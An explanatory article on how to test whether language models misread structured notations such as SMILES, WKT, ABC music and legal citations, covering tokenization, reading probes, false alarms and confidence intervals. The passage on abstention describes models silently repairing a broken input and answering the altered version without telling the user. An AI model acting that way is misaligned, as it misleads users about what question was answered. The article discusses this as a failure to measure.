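# When a language model cannot read an input format: how to test for it and get the model to say so

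## What it means for a model to be unable to read a format

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Most of what people give it is ordinary prose, but they also paste in molecules, map outlines, tunes and court citations, each in its own notation. A format, or notation, is a set of written conventions for encoding content. Reading a format means recovering what the input encodes before reasoning about it. For example, the model has to work out which atoms are bonded, where the corners of an outline lie, or how long each note lasts. A model that misreads its input can still reason well about the wrong object, and its answer will look as fluent as a good one.

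### A parser stops, a language model continues

Conventional software handles such notations with a parser, a program that reads a format by its rules and rejects input that breaks them. Open Babel's *SMILES format using Smiley parser (smy)*, a documentation page from a chemistry toolkit, lists the errors of one strict parser for SMILES, the usual way to write a molecule as a line of text. Given `CC)CC`, the parser stops, reports an unmatched branch closing and marks the place. Databricks' *WKT_PARSE_ERROR error condition* documents a similar message for map data. A function that requires a polygon but gets `POINT EMPTY` returns "Invalid or unsupported type 'POINT' at position 1". The text is well formed, but this function does not accept points.

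Open Babel's standard SMILES parser is more lenient and seldom describes the specific problem. Under *The abc music standard 2.1* (2011), which governs a plain-text notation for tunes, programs should interpret files marked version 2.1 or later strictly and show errors to the user. Older or unmarked files get a loose interpretation, which can differ between programs. But in each case a programmer decided how lenient to be, and a user can look up that decision.

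A language model has no step that rejects text in a format it cannot read. Its first component is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the pieces the model works on, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. *KL3M Tokenizers* (Bommarito, Katz and Bommarito, 2025) describes the common method for building that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. Common words end up as one token and rare strings as several short ones. If the vocabulary keeps every basic character, the tokenizer can process any text.

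Some specialised chemistry models have an "unknown" token for input outside their vocabulary. Their tokenizers treat an atom in square brackets, together with its charge, isotope and so on, as one token. *Where to cut, how deep* (2026) puts the number of possible bracketed atoms above 28 trillion, so no vocabulary holds them all, and the tokenizer replaces the missing ones with the unknown token. Wadell, Bhutani and Viswanathan (2024), in *Tokenization for Molecular Foundation Models*, found that for one family of these tokenizers the unknown token made up 18.9% of the output on a standard collection of molecules, and about half on a collection rich in bracketed atoms. The general-purpose tokenizers they tested, including those of GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma, never produced it. That is usually an advantage because no information is lost, but it also means that the token sequence doesn't show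 whether a notation was common or rare in the model's training data.

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, so it can always continue the text, even when it cannot read the input. "I cannot read this notation" is one possible continuation. The model writes this only if training has made it likely, and training and grading tend to reward guessing.

### Tokens that cut across the notation

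The tokenizer's merges are based on how often characters appear together in general text, which has little to do with the grammar of a notation. In SMILES, the common solvent toluene is written `Cc1ccccc1`, which describes one carbon attached to a ring of six. The two 1s mark the atoms where the ring closes. *The Tokenization Bottleneck* (Kalamkar, Letcher et al., 2025) shows that Llama 3's tokenizer splits this string into `Cc`, `1`, `cc`, `ccc`, `1`. The first token combines the carbon outside the ring with the first carbon inside it, and the other five ring carbons are split between a token of two and a token of three. To count the atoms, the model must have learned how many each token contains.

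The same token can also stand for two different things. `Sc` means the element scandium inside square brackets and a sulphur atom next to a ring carbon outside them. Wadell and colleagues found that ChemBERTa, a chemistry model, uses the same token for both, and that this ambiguity occurs more than half a million times in a large public database of compounds. The way tokenizers split legal text looks less harmful. Bommarito and colleagues give the example of `Fed. R. Civ. P. 56(a)`, a rule of US federal civil procedure, which the GPT-4o and Llama 3 tokenizers split into ten tokens, with every abbreviating period separate from its letters.

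How much harm awkward token splits do is unsettled. All the characters are still there, and a model can learn to reassemble them. Wadell and colleagues call the downstream effect of the ambiguities unclear, given how well such models perform in practice. Kalamkar and colleagues trained a small model, Llama3-8B, on chemistry text with and without about 17,800 extra tokens, most of them chemical fragments. With the extra tokens, it predicted the exact product of a reaction 2,507 times out of 4,062, compared with 201 times without them. But the extra tokens reduced exact matches from 357 to 77 out of 2,993 when the model had to turn a SMILES string into a molecular formula, a task close to pure reading. A plausible reason is that a token holding a whole ring helps with chemistry but hides the atoms that the model must count to write a formula. An awkward split is therefore a reason to test a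 format, but it does not show that a model misreads it, especially a model much larger and newer than Llama3-8B.

### Four specimens

**A polygon.** Well-known text, or WKT, is a notation for shapes on a map:

`POLYGON((0 0, 4 0, 4 3, 0 3, 0 0))`

The outer parentheses hold the polygon, and the inner ones hold a ring, which is a closed outline. Any further ring would cut a hole in the polygon. Each pair of numbers gives a horizontal coordinate and then a vertical one. The last of the five pairs repeats the first to close the outline, so the shape has four corners, but a reader that only counts pairs gets five. The shape is a rectangle 4 units wide and 3 high, with an area of 12.

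The string `CC(C)O` describes a molecule. Each letter is an atom, neighbouring letters share a single bond, and parentheses enclose a branch, so the second carbon is bonded to the first carbon, the carbon in the branch, and the oxygen. The string leaves out the molecule's other eight atoms, which are hydrogens that fill the remaining bonds. The molecule is isopropanol (rubbing alcohol), C₃H₈O. `OC(C)C` is the same molecule written from the other end, while `CCCO` has the same formula but is a different alcohol.

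**A bar of music.** ABC notation puts settings in header lines and notes in the body. With `M:4/4` (the meter) and `L:1/8` (the length of a plain letter), the bar

`CDEF GABc|`

is eight eighth notes, which exactly fill a 4/4 bar. *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) includes a short primer: capitals cover the octave from middle C, lower case the octave above, a digit multiplies the length, so that `G2` here would be a quarter note, and the vertical line ends the bar. The bar is thus a scale from middle C to the next C. Its meaning depends on lines outside it. Under `M:2/4` with no `L:` line, *The abc music standard 2.1* sets the default length to a sixteenth note, because 2/4 as a decimal is below 0.75, and the same characters then last half as long. Under `K:D`, a key with two sharps, both Cs and the F become sharp.

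**A case citation.** A US court decision has an address in a printed series. In

*Blackwell v. Eskin*, 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 (Pa. Super. Ct. 2007)

the case name comes first, then the volume (916), the reporter, which is the series of books (`A.2d`, the Atlantic Reporter, second series), the page where the decision begins (1123), the pincite, which is the exact place the writer relies on (1128–29), and finally the court and the year. Unlike the other three specimens, a citation does not contain what it stands for. It points to a document somewhere else.

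### Valid, and still wrong

An input can be faulty at different levels. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with three nearly identical strings.

- `C#C=C)` lacks syntactic validity. It has a closing parenthesis with no opening one, so a parser cannot turn it into a molecule at all.
- `C#C=C` parses but lacks semantic validity. `#` is a triple bond and `=` a double bond, which gives the middle carbon five bonds where carbon can have four.
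- `C=C=C` is valid on both counts. It is a real compound, allene.

A valid string can still be incorrect. If the sender meant propyne, `C#CC`, but wrote `C=C=C`, no program can detect the mistake from the string alone, because that requires knowing what the sender meant.

Map data has the same levels. *Geometry Well-Formedness and Validity*, a page in the MySQL database manual, separates "syntactically well-formed" from "geometrically valid". Deleting the last pair from the rectangle above leaves the ring open, so the database raises an error on import. Reordering the corners as `POLYGON((0 0, 4 3, 4 0, 0 3, 0 0))` makes the outline cross itself like a bow tie. MySQL accepts this shape because it skips the validity check to save computation, and the manual warns that later calculations may return an undefined result. The textbook area formula gives 0 because the two halves cancel. Swapping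 the two coordinates in every pair of the original produces a rectangle that passes every check and has the right area, but stands upright when it should lie flat.

Checking a citation's grammar catches very few errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) discusses "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", which is correctly formatted. It takes a lookup to find that the decision at 995 F.2d 348 is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lawyer's citation of *Blackwell v. Eskin* in a 2025 brief is even harder to catch, because the decision exists but, as Liu and colleagues report, does not contain the point it was cited for.

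SELFIES, an alternative to the SMILES notation, removes the lower levels altogether. Every sequence of permitted symbols decodes to a valid molecule, so a typing error that stays within the alphabet produces a different molecule and no error message. Tao and colleagues had GPT-4 write molecules from verbal descriptions in both notations. After they removed any symbols outside the alphabet, all of the SELFIES outputs were valid and 17.9% matched the target exactly. Of the SMILES outputs, 89.9% were valid and 28.0% matched exactly. The test involved writing rather than reading, and the model is old, but the results are a good reason not to treat validity as a measure of competence.

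### Broken input and misread input

An input is broken if it violates the rules of its format or describes something impossible, as `C#C=C)`, `C#C=C` and the bow tie do. Any competent reader should reject it. A sound input follows the rules and has a definite meaning. A model that takes `CC(C)O` for the straight-chain alcohol `CCCO` has misread a sound input, and another model, or the next release of the same one, may read it correctly.

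*Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues of how language models decline to answer, formalizes this difference. It gives a system three scores between 0 and 1: a(x), how far the input x can be answered at all; c(x, y), the model's confidence in its answer y; and h, whether the request and the answer fit human values, which matters little for file formats. The system abstains fully if any score is 0 and answers if all are 1. In between, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. Broken input concerns a(x), which depends on the input alone. For a format with a strict parser, ordinary software can compute much of a(x) without a model. Misread input concerns c(x, y), which a parser cannot compute because the string itself is valid.

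Objecting to broken input doesn't show that a model can tell when it is misreading. A model can reject `C#C=C)` by counting parentheses, and `C#C=C` by knowing that carbon forms at most four bonds. Neither check requires it to know how reliably it reads branches, long strings or rings. If it misreads `CC(C)O`, which is valid, the string contains no error for it to detect. Conversely, a model that silently repairs a broken string may still read valid strings very well.

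Most experiments on whether models object to bad requests use broken or otherwise unanswerable inputs, so their results are much stronger evidence about a(x) than about c(x, y).

### What the model can do about it

A flag is a statement by the model that the input is broken or that the model cannot read it reliably. A miss is a broken or misread input that the model answers without a flag, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound input that the model reads correctly. A test has to measure both, because a model that flags every input has no misses but raises a false alarm on every sound input it reads correctly.

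| Input | Answer without a flag | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | Miss | Appropriate |
| Sound, but misread | Miss | Appropriate, if the model puts the problem in its own reading |
| Sound, and read correctly | Appropriate | False alarm |

The condition in the middle row matters in practice because a model that misreads a good string and calls it broken is right to report a problem, but sends the user looking for an error that does not exist.

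Silent repair is a kind of miss in which the model answers a changed version of the input without saying that it changed anything. Suppose a user asks whether the molecule `C#C=C)` contains a triple bond. Dropping the parenthesis still leaves a carbon with five bonds, so the model has to change something else too. The answer is yes if it repairs the string to propyne and no if it repairs it to allene, so the repair determines the answer without the user knowing. Tao and colleagues built a tool that openly repairs invalid strings by fixed rules, which is reasonable for cleaning up a model's own output. But when someone else wrote the string, a repair is a guess about what they meant, and the model should tell them about it.

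Abstention means withholding a definite answer, by declining, stating uncertainty or asking a question. It overlaps with flagging, but a model can flag a problem and still answer, or decline without giving any reason. Wen and colleagues distinguish full abstention from partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then suggests an answer anyway. They also list five forms that the wording takes:

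1. saying that it cannot assist;
2. refuting the query;
3. setting out several views without choosing;
4. answering cautiously, with a disclaimer, because of a perceived risk;
5. declining for lack of knowledge or certainty.

These responses differ greatly in usefulness when the problem is the input format. Refuting the query is appropriate when the string is broken, especially if the model points to the fault, while declining for lack of knowledge is appropriate when the model misreads a valid string. If the model only says "I cannot assist", the user can't tell which of the two has happened. A disclaimer attached to every answer tells the user nothing about any particular one. Wen and colleagues count ignoring or reframing a question as a failure to follow instructions, not as abstention. Silently repairing the input is a clear case of such a failure.

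The model then has four acceptable responses. It can answer, if it reads the input correctly. It can flag the problem. It can ask the user, which works best when a broken input has a few likely repairs ("did you mean `C#CC` or `C=C=C`?") or when the user could supply the same content in another form, such as the compound's name. If it has the tools, it can also pass the input to a parser and reason from the output. For SMILES or WKT, the parser can do much of the reading as well as the checking. For a legal citation, the parser can only separate volume from page, and the model still needs a database to identify the case.

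## Designing a test that separates reading from reasoning

Suppose a model treats `CC(C)O` and `CCCO` as the same compound. It may have lost track of the parentheses, or it may have read both strings correctly and not known that moving the oxygen makes a different alcohol. A parser would fix only the misreading. A useful test therefore needs questions about reading alone, plus a comparison of the model's performance on the same task with and without a program that does the reading for it.

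### List what people will paste in

The test should sample the inputs that the deployed model will receive, which may be very different from the examples in a format's manual. For each format, the samples should cover the dialects in use and the range of lengths.

The same characters can mean different things in different dialects of a format. Some mapping systems put latitude first in a coordinate pair and others put longitude first. An ABC tune without an `L:` line gets its note lengths from the meter.

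A model that is accurate on short inputs may be much less accurate on long ones. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models programs in a C-like language, with formal rules for running them, and asked for the final value of every variable. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on at least 99% of the hand-written programs, which had a median length of 81 tokens, but on only 69% of the machine-generated ones, which had a median of 9,183. The machine-generated programs were also more deeply nested, so length isn't the only cause, but long real inputs tend to be more complicated too. It makes sense to group test items by length and score each group separately.

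### Write probes that a program can mark

A reading probe is a question that tests only reading and whose answer a program can compute. Good probes are hard to answer by a shortcut. For each specimen from the previous section, the table shows a shortcut that the probe catches.

| Input | Reading probe | Answer | Shortcut it catches | Question that also needs reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `POLYGON((0 0, 4 0, 4 3, 0 3, 0 0))` | How many distinct corners? | 4 | Counting pairs gives 5 | Would a 5-by-2 carpet fit inside? |
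| `CC(C)O` | How many carbons are bonded to the carbon that carries the oxygen? | 2 | Counting letters can't tell it from `CCCO`, where the answer is 1 | What does mild oxidation produce? |
| `CDEF GABc\|` under `K:D` | How many notes are sharp? | 3 | Counting sharp signs gives 0 | Which chord fits the bar? |
| 916 A.2d 1123, 1128–29 | On which page does the cited passage start? | 1128 | Taking the first page number gives 1123 | Does the passage support the argument? |

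A model may also answer from memory. Isopropanol is so common that a model may recognise the string and recall the structure without working through the notation. Most test items should therefore be newly generated or rewritten in an unusual but legal way, such as `OC(C)C` for isopropanol. The answers should also vary. If four in five test molecules have no ring, a model that always answers "none" scores 80% on a ring-counting probe.

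### Put the same content in another notation

The comparison works best when each item appears as a reading probe in the notation, as the task question in the notation, and as the same question with its content in plain words or in a notation the model handles well. A program should do the conversion. If the model fails the task in the original notation but succeeds after conversion, the notation is hurting its performance, and the reading probe helps show whether misreading is the reason. If it fails after conversion too, the notation is not the main problem.

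*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) held content fixed in this way for programming. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 short problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding a longest increasing subsequence. They asked five models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which are designed as puzzles or jokes. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight commands that operate on a tape of memory cells. Another, Whitespace, consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompts included each language's documentation.

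The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in any esoteric language was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved at its highest reasoning setting in Befunge-98, a grid-based language. No model solved anything in Whitespace. Three worked examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points.

That result was soon out of date. The *EsoLang-Bench* project page (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) for the first version, from March, gives 13.8% on Brainfuck as the best score by coding agents, which can run their programs and revise them. In June, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested agents on four of the five languages, with unlimited use of an interpreter and three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 11.3%.

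GPT-5.4 solved 2 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with documentation alone and 5 with up to five rounds of interpreter feedback. As an agent that had to write Brainfuck directly, it solved 29. When Sharma and colleagues let it write Python programs that produced the Brainfuck code, it solved 79. The notation and the problems were the same throughout, so a large part of the original gap came from the difficulty of tracking tape positions by hand, a task that is easy for a Python program.

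Both benchmarks test writing, so they are only indirect evidence about reading. A model can often follow a notation that it can't produce reliably.

*Measuring Representation Robustness in Large Language Models for Geometry* (Jawandhia, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing reading. Its framework, GeoRepEval, presents 158 school geometry problems in ordinary Euclidean wording, in coordinates, and in vectors. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest gap of the eleven models tested, with 60% correct in the Euclidean form and 46% in the vector form. GPT-5.1's scores varied less, from 50% to 56%.

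They also report Invariance@3, the share of problems that a model gets right in all three forms (Euclidean, coordinate and vector). It can never exceed the model's score on its weakest form. It was 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4% for Llama 3.1 8B. For someone who can't control which notation users choose, Invariance@3 is more relevant than the average score across the forms.

But the three forms don't require the same work. The area of a right triangle with legs 5 and 12 is half their product. In vector form, the solver may have to find two displacement vectors, take their cross product and halve its length. Jawandhia and colleagues controlled statistically for prompt length and symbol density, and the form still made a significant difference for 8 of 11 models. They did not control for the number of solution steps, so the gaps they found between forms mix misreading with errors in longer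 arithmetic. Reading probes on the same items, such as asking for the coordinates of one corner, would have helped separate the two.

Two versions of a problem can also have equal content but require different amounts of reasoning. *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026) compares algebra problems told as stories with the same problems written as equations. In one story, a man rides out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, taking six hours in all. The symbolic version is x(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. Whoever wrote that equation had already turned the story into algebra, which is most of the problem. A fair conversion changes how the content is written but leaves all the reasoning to the model.

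### Find where the failure sits

Thimmaiah and colleagues checked whether models could read their formal rules, which use a dense logical notation, before testing reasoning. They had models match single rules to plain descriptions, and descriptions to rules, with five options per question. The wrong options came from closely related rules where possible, so that a model could not find the answer just by spotting a plus sign. Each task had 200 questions per version of the rules. Most models scored close to 100%, although Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini reached at most around 80 to 90% on one of the tasks.

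The researchers then changed the rules in two ways. In one version, familiar operators traded meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In the other, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the operators and keywords, with the structure of the language unchanged. These are the percentages of short, hand-written programs for which each model predicted the final values correctly, under one of the two rule systems in the study:

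| Model | Standard rules | New symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 86 | 7 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 95 | 63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 99 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 98 |

QwQ 32B could pick out the rule that made `+` subtract, but mostly failed to apply it when running a program. Since the model could read the rules one at a time, this is a failure to reason with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no trouble with short programs, but on the long machine-generated ones it scored 26% or 39% under swapped meanings, depending on the rule system.

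These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. A familiar symbol with a changed meaning hurt their performance more than a symbol they had never seen. This suggests that a dialect that looks like the common version of a format needs more test items than one that looks strange. Passing a reading probe also isn't enough to clear a format for use, because the model may read correctly when asked to and then go back to the symbol's usual meaning during a longer task.

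In the opposite case, the model fails at reading. In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) disguised ten languages with a cipher that replaces each vowel with another vowel and each consonant with another consonant. The French for "This is an example sentence" becomes "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ". The grammar is still French, which GPT-5.1 knows well, so the only obstacle is the altered spelling.

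Researchers gave GPT-5.1 150 enciphered texts from five languages and asked it to name the language, work out the cipher, recover the original and translate it into English. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French texts, it consistently guessed English. The recovered originals scored under 5 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap in words and phrases, which is close to random. For Polish, it often named the right language, but its decipherments were no better. A model that correctly identifies a SMILES string may also be unable to read it, so naming the format is a poor test of reading.

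The translations looked better than the decipherments when the prompt included word lists and example translations. With that help, they averaged 36 on chrF, which measures character overlap, compared with 23 without it and 61 for the undisguised languages. Bafna and colleagues attribute the gain to the supplied word meanings and examples. A format test can go wrong in the same way if the prompt includes a compound's name, a tune's title or a description of the building in a drawing, so reading probes should leave such clues out.

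The model had no key, and breaking an unknown cipher from a short text is hard. The experiment shows what a complete reading failure looks like, but not how often one happens with a format that has a published specification.

### Is an unfamiliar notation just harder?

Brainfuck is rare in training data, but it is also awkward by design, even for people, so a low score could reflect either. Sharma and Chopra respond to this objection mainly by citing difficult mathematics that AI systems have solved. This shows that models can solve some hard problems, but it is weak evidence that they can handle hard notations. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that establishing the cause would require a synthetic language of matched complexity and varying amounts of training on it, an experiment that only someone who trains models can run.

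An easier control, used by Thimmaiah and colleagues, is to rename the symbols but keep the grammar, the programs and the number of steps the same. Any drop in score then comes from the new symbols. The drop was small on short programs, but on machine-generated ones GPT-5-mini fell from 55% to 23% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 69% to 47%. Unfamiliar symbols can therefore lower scores even when the underlying problem is no harder. The new symbols came from a rare script that roughly doubled the median number of tokens in the machine-generated programs, so a careful tester would pick replacements that the tokenizer splits about as finely as the originals.

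Converting the problems to another format is another control, but the model shouldn't do the conversion itself. Jawandhia and colleagues asked models to rewrite problems in Euclidean form before solving them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 45% to 97% on the vector problems. Its score on the Euclidean problems, which needed no conversion, also rose, from 58% to at least 95%. Something else about the two-stage procedure must have helped, so conversion can explain perhaps 15 of the 52 points gained on the vector problems. The comparison would be clean if a program did the conversion and both conditions used the same prompt and number of model calls.

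Whether a format is rare or hard matters when choosing a remedy, because more training examples mainly help with rarity, while a parser helps with both. A deployer who only wants to know how often the model misreads the format doesn't need to know the cause.

### Break sound inputs in known ways

All of the experiments above use sound inputs. To test whether a model notices broken ones, the tester has to corrupt sound inputs in ways that take more and more knowledge to detect. For the rectangle, a deleted final parenthesis is the easiest to catch, since counting is enough. The unclosed outline from the previous section is harder, and the bow tie is harder still. The version with swapped coordinates serves as a control. The tester knows it is suspicious, but it is still a sound input, so a model that calls it broken is raising a false alarm.

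Random damage is an unreliable way to make broken inputs because it often produces another valid one. Deleting one `C` from `CCCO` leaves `CCO`, which is drinking alcohol. A strict parser and a validity checker should confirm that every input meant to be broken is invalid. It also helps to pair each broken input with the valid one it came from and ask the same question about both. Otherwise the broken inputs may differ in length or subject, and the model could appear to detect faults when it is reacting to those differences.

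### Score accuracy, misses and false alarms separately

False alarms are hard to count because a model that flags an intact input and stops hasn't shown whether it could read it. The tester can solve this by running each intact item in two separate conversations, one where the prompt requires an answer to the reading probe and one where the model does the task and is free to flag the input.

Suppose a test has 60 sound and 60 broken inputs. In the forced run, the model reads 54 of the sound inputs correctly, an accuracy of 90%. In the free run, it flags 3 of those 54, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. It also flags 45 of the 60 broken inputs but only 1 of the 6 sound inputs it misread, so it misses 25% of the broken inputs and 5 of the 6 misread ones. A combined score of 46 problems caught out of 66 would hide how much worse it is at flagging its own misreadings.

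The two runs can disagree by chance, since a model may read an input correctly once and not the next time. Repeating the forced run a few times shows how often this happens.

### Check that the grader is not what fails

A program that marks answers can grade them wrongly. Jawandhia and colleagues found that their automatic scoring had trouble with "1/2" where the answer key had "0.5", and with expressions such as arccos(1/sqrt(3)). People reviewed 15 to 20% of the 5,214 answers, a larger percentage than the largest gap between notations in the study. Such errors are especially harmful if one notation leads the model to write answers in unusual forms, because the grading errors then look like a difference in the model's performance between notations. A strict parser also misgraded answers in a study of how models read numbers, which a later section discusses.

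How a test handles unusable replies can change its results. Gemma 2 9B gave valid replies to only 110 of the 158 geometry problems, and its reported accuracy of 29% on the Euclidean form excludes the other 48. Counting those as wrong would lower it to about 20%.

Nath and colleagues handled this more transparently by logging badly formatted answers, violations of the output instructions and crashes of model-written code separately from wrong mathematics. The separation matters in the word problem about the man on the bus, where the exact answer is 360/23 miles. A grader that accepts only exact answers would reject 15.65 from a model that had understood the whole problem.

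Before the main run, the grader should mark answers already known to be right or wrong, written in various spellings. After the run, someone should read a random sample of the replies it marked right and another of those it marked wrong for each notation.

### Decide how many items are enough

A model that makes no errors on 60 probes may still have an error rate of about 5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^60. Setting this to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049, so the upper limit is 4.9% at 95% confidence. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of probes, so lowering it to 1% requires about 300 probes with no errors.

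For 6 errors in 60, the observed rate is 10%. The Wilson interval, a standard method that behaves well for small samples, has these limits, where p is the observed rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.1 and n = 60, this becomes (0.132 ± 0.082) / 1.064, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4.7% to 20.1%. Even the scores of 80 out of 80 in the study by Sharma and colleagues are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 95.4%.

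Estimating the rate of missed misreadings takes far more items, because only misread inputs count towards it. In the invented example above, 5 misses out of 6 gives an interval from 44% to 97%. A model that misreads 10% of sound inputs must be tested on about 600 of them to produce 60 misreadings. All of these calculations also assume that items are independent, so ten questions about the same molecule count as closer to one item than to ten.

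Comparing two notations takes fewer problems if each problem appears in both, because problems the model solves in both or fails in both don't affect the comparison. McNemar's test uses only the problems solved in one notation and failed in the other. In the geometry data, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 25 problems in Euclidean form that it failed in vector form, and 5 the other way round. If the notation made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3 times in 10,000. For GPT-5.1 the split was 11 to 5, and one at least that uneven would occur about one time in five.

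## Testing chemical strings

Chemistry is a good place to start testing because free software such as RDKit can compute the right answer to almost any question about a molecule's structure. Researchers have used it to generate thousands of reading probes. Scores have risen quickly since 2025, but a model can get some of the high scores without reading the string properly.

### What makes SMILES hard to read

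A SMILES string represents a molecule atom by atom on one line. Because molecules branch and loop, bonded atoms are often far apart in the string. After a branch in parentheses, the next atom attaches to the one before the opening parenthesis, however long the branch is.

Digits mark rings, and two atoms with the same digit share a bond. Naphthalene, the compound in old-fashioned mothballs, is written `c1ccc2ccccc2c1`. You can read it by hand by numbering the ten carbons from left to right.

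1. Neighbouring letters share a bond, which gives nine bonds, from 1–2 to 9–10.
2. The two 1s sit on carbons 1 and 10, so these share a bond too, although they are at opposite ends of the string.
3. The two 2s add a bond between carbons 4 and 9.
4. That makes 11 bonds between 10 atoms. The number of rings is bonds minus atoms plus one, so there are 2.
5. One ring consists of carbons 4 to 9. The other runs 1, 2, 3, 4, jumps to 9, and returns through 10 to 1. Each has six atoms.
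6. Carbons 4 and 9 have three carbon neighbours and no hydrogen. The other eight have one hydrogen each, so the formula is C₁₀H₈.

A model can get the number of rings without any of this by counting pairs of digits. To get the ring sizes, it might count the atoms from the first 1 to the second, which gives ten instead of six. But naphthalene can also be written as `c1cccc2c1cccc2`, and for that string the same shortcut gives the right size for both rings.

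Lower-case letters mark aromatic atoms, whose ring bonds are between single and double. Chemists can also write the molecule in "kekulised" form, with capitals and alternating double bonds, as `C1=CC=C2C=CC=CC2=C1`. The reader then has to work out that the rings are aromatic.

The marks `@` and `@@` distinguish molecules that are mirror images of each other. Seen from the marked atom's first neighbour in the string, its other neighbours, in the order listed, run anticlockwise for `@` and clockwise for `@@`. `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](C(=O)O)N` are the same form of the amino acid alanine, because the second string reverses both the order of two neighbours and the mark. A model that only compares the marks will mistake them for mirror images.

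One molecule therefore has many valid strings. Chemistry software can convert any of them to a canonical string, using fixed rules for where to start and which branch to follow first. A randomised string starts at a random atom and takes the branches in random order. Both describe the same molecule, so a model that reads the notation by its rules should do equally well on both.

### Parsing or shortcuts?

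Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, tested models without chemistry tools on ChemIQ, a set of 816 program-generated questions that require short written answers, not multiple choice. The best reasoning models of the time, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, got 50% to 57% right, while models that answered without extended reasoning got 3% to 7%. On the basic task of counting carbon atoms, GPT-4o was right 4% of the time and o3-mini 70% to 92%, depending on its reasoning setting.

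One task asked for the number of bonds on the shortest path between two marked atoms. At its highest setting, o3-mini was right on 89% of canonical strings. With randomised strings, its performance fell by about 40% at all three settings. But the canonical strings always began with one of the marked atoms, so the position of the other often revealed the distance. Part of the drop therefore comes from removing this hint.

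The atom-mapping task gives a cleaner comparison. The model received two strings for the same molecule and had to match each atom in one to its counterpart in the other. At its highest setting, o3-mini solved 52% of the pairs when both strings were fully random. It solved 69% when each string started at a random atom but otherwise followed the canonical rules, so that long stretches of the two strings could match character for character.

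Runcie and colleagues conclude that reasoning models may use heuristics and do not reliably parse the whole molecule. But a model probably could not map half of the fully random pairs, some with as many as 24 atoms, by matching characters alone. o3-mini also named molecules about as well from randomised strings as from canonical ones. Most likely, these models could trace a structure but often took a shortcut or lost track. A score on canonical strings alone is probably too optimistic if users will paste strings from many different programs.

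The way answers are marked can also greatly affect scores on ChemIQ. DeepSeek R1 often did not follow the required answer format, and its score rose from 24% to 50% when Runcie and colleagues used a more flexible program to extract the answers.

Newer benchmarks make shortcuts harder. Models had saturated many ChemIQ tasks by the time of *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026). *MolecularIQ* has 5,111 questions and randomly varies whether a string is canonical and whether it is kekulised. It also pairs most counting questions with one that asks which atoms are involved. For naphthalene, "how many rings?" would come with "which atoms are in them?", and a model can't answer the second question by counting the digits in the string. TxGemma-27B, one of the better chemistry-specialised models, got 7.0% of the counting questions right but 1.8% of those that asked for positions.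 *Back to Basics* (2026) goes further by having models convert a string into a full list of which atoms connect to which. This task is close to a complete reading probe, since the list contains every bond and leaves little room for a lucky guess.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

In *Improving Chemical Understanding of LLMs via SMILES Parsing*, Jang, Kim and Ahn (2025) measured how badly general models read SMILES before reasoning models became common. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five worked examples per task and tested them on molecules from a public collection. They also trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 50,000 molecules for each task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

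| Task | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a given chemical group present? | 87.5 | 89.1 | 98.9 |
| How many rings of a given size? | 59.6 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| How long is the longest carbon chain? | 28.6 | 29.8 | 98.5 |
| Rewrite the string in canonical form | 10.8 | 14.8 | 94.6 |
| Join two fragments into one molecule | 19.3 | 15.1 | 90.1 |

The first task is a yes-or-no question, so guessing gives about 50%, and many chemical groups can be recognised from a short run of characters. The general models did much worse when the answer depended on the whole molecule. The trained model's scores suggest that the general models lacked practice, since a small model can learn the notation from examples that software generates automatically. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

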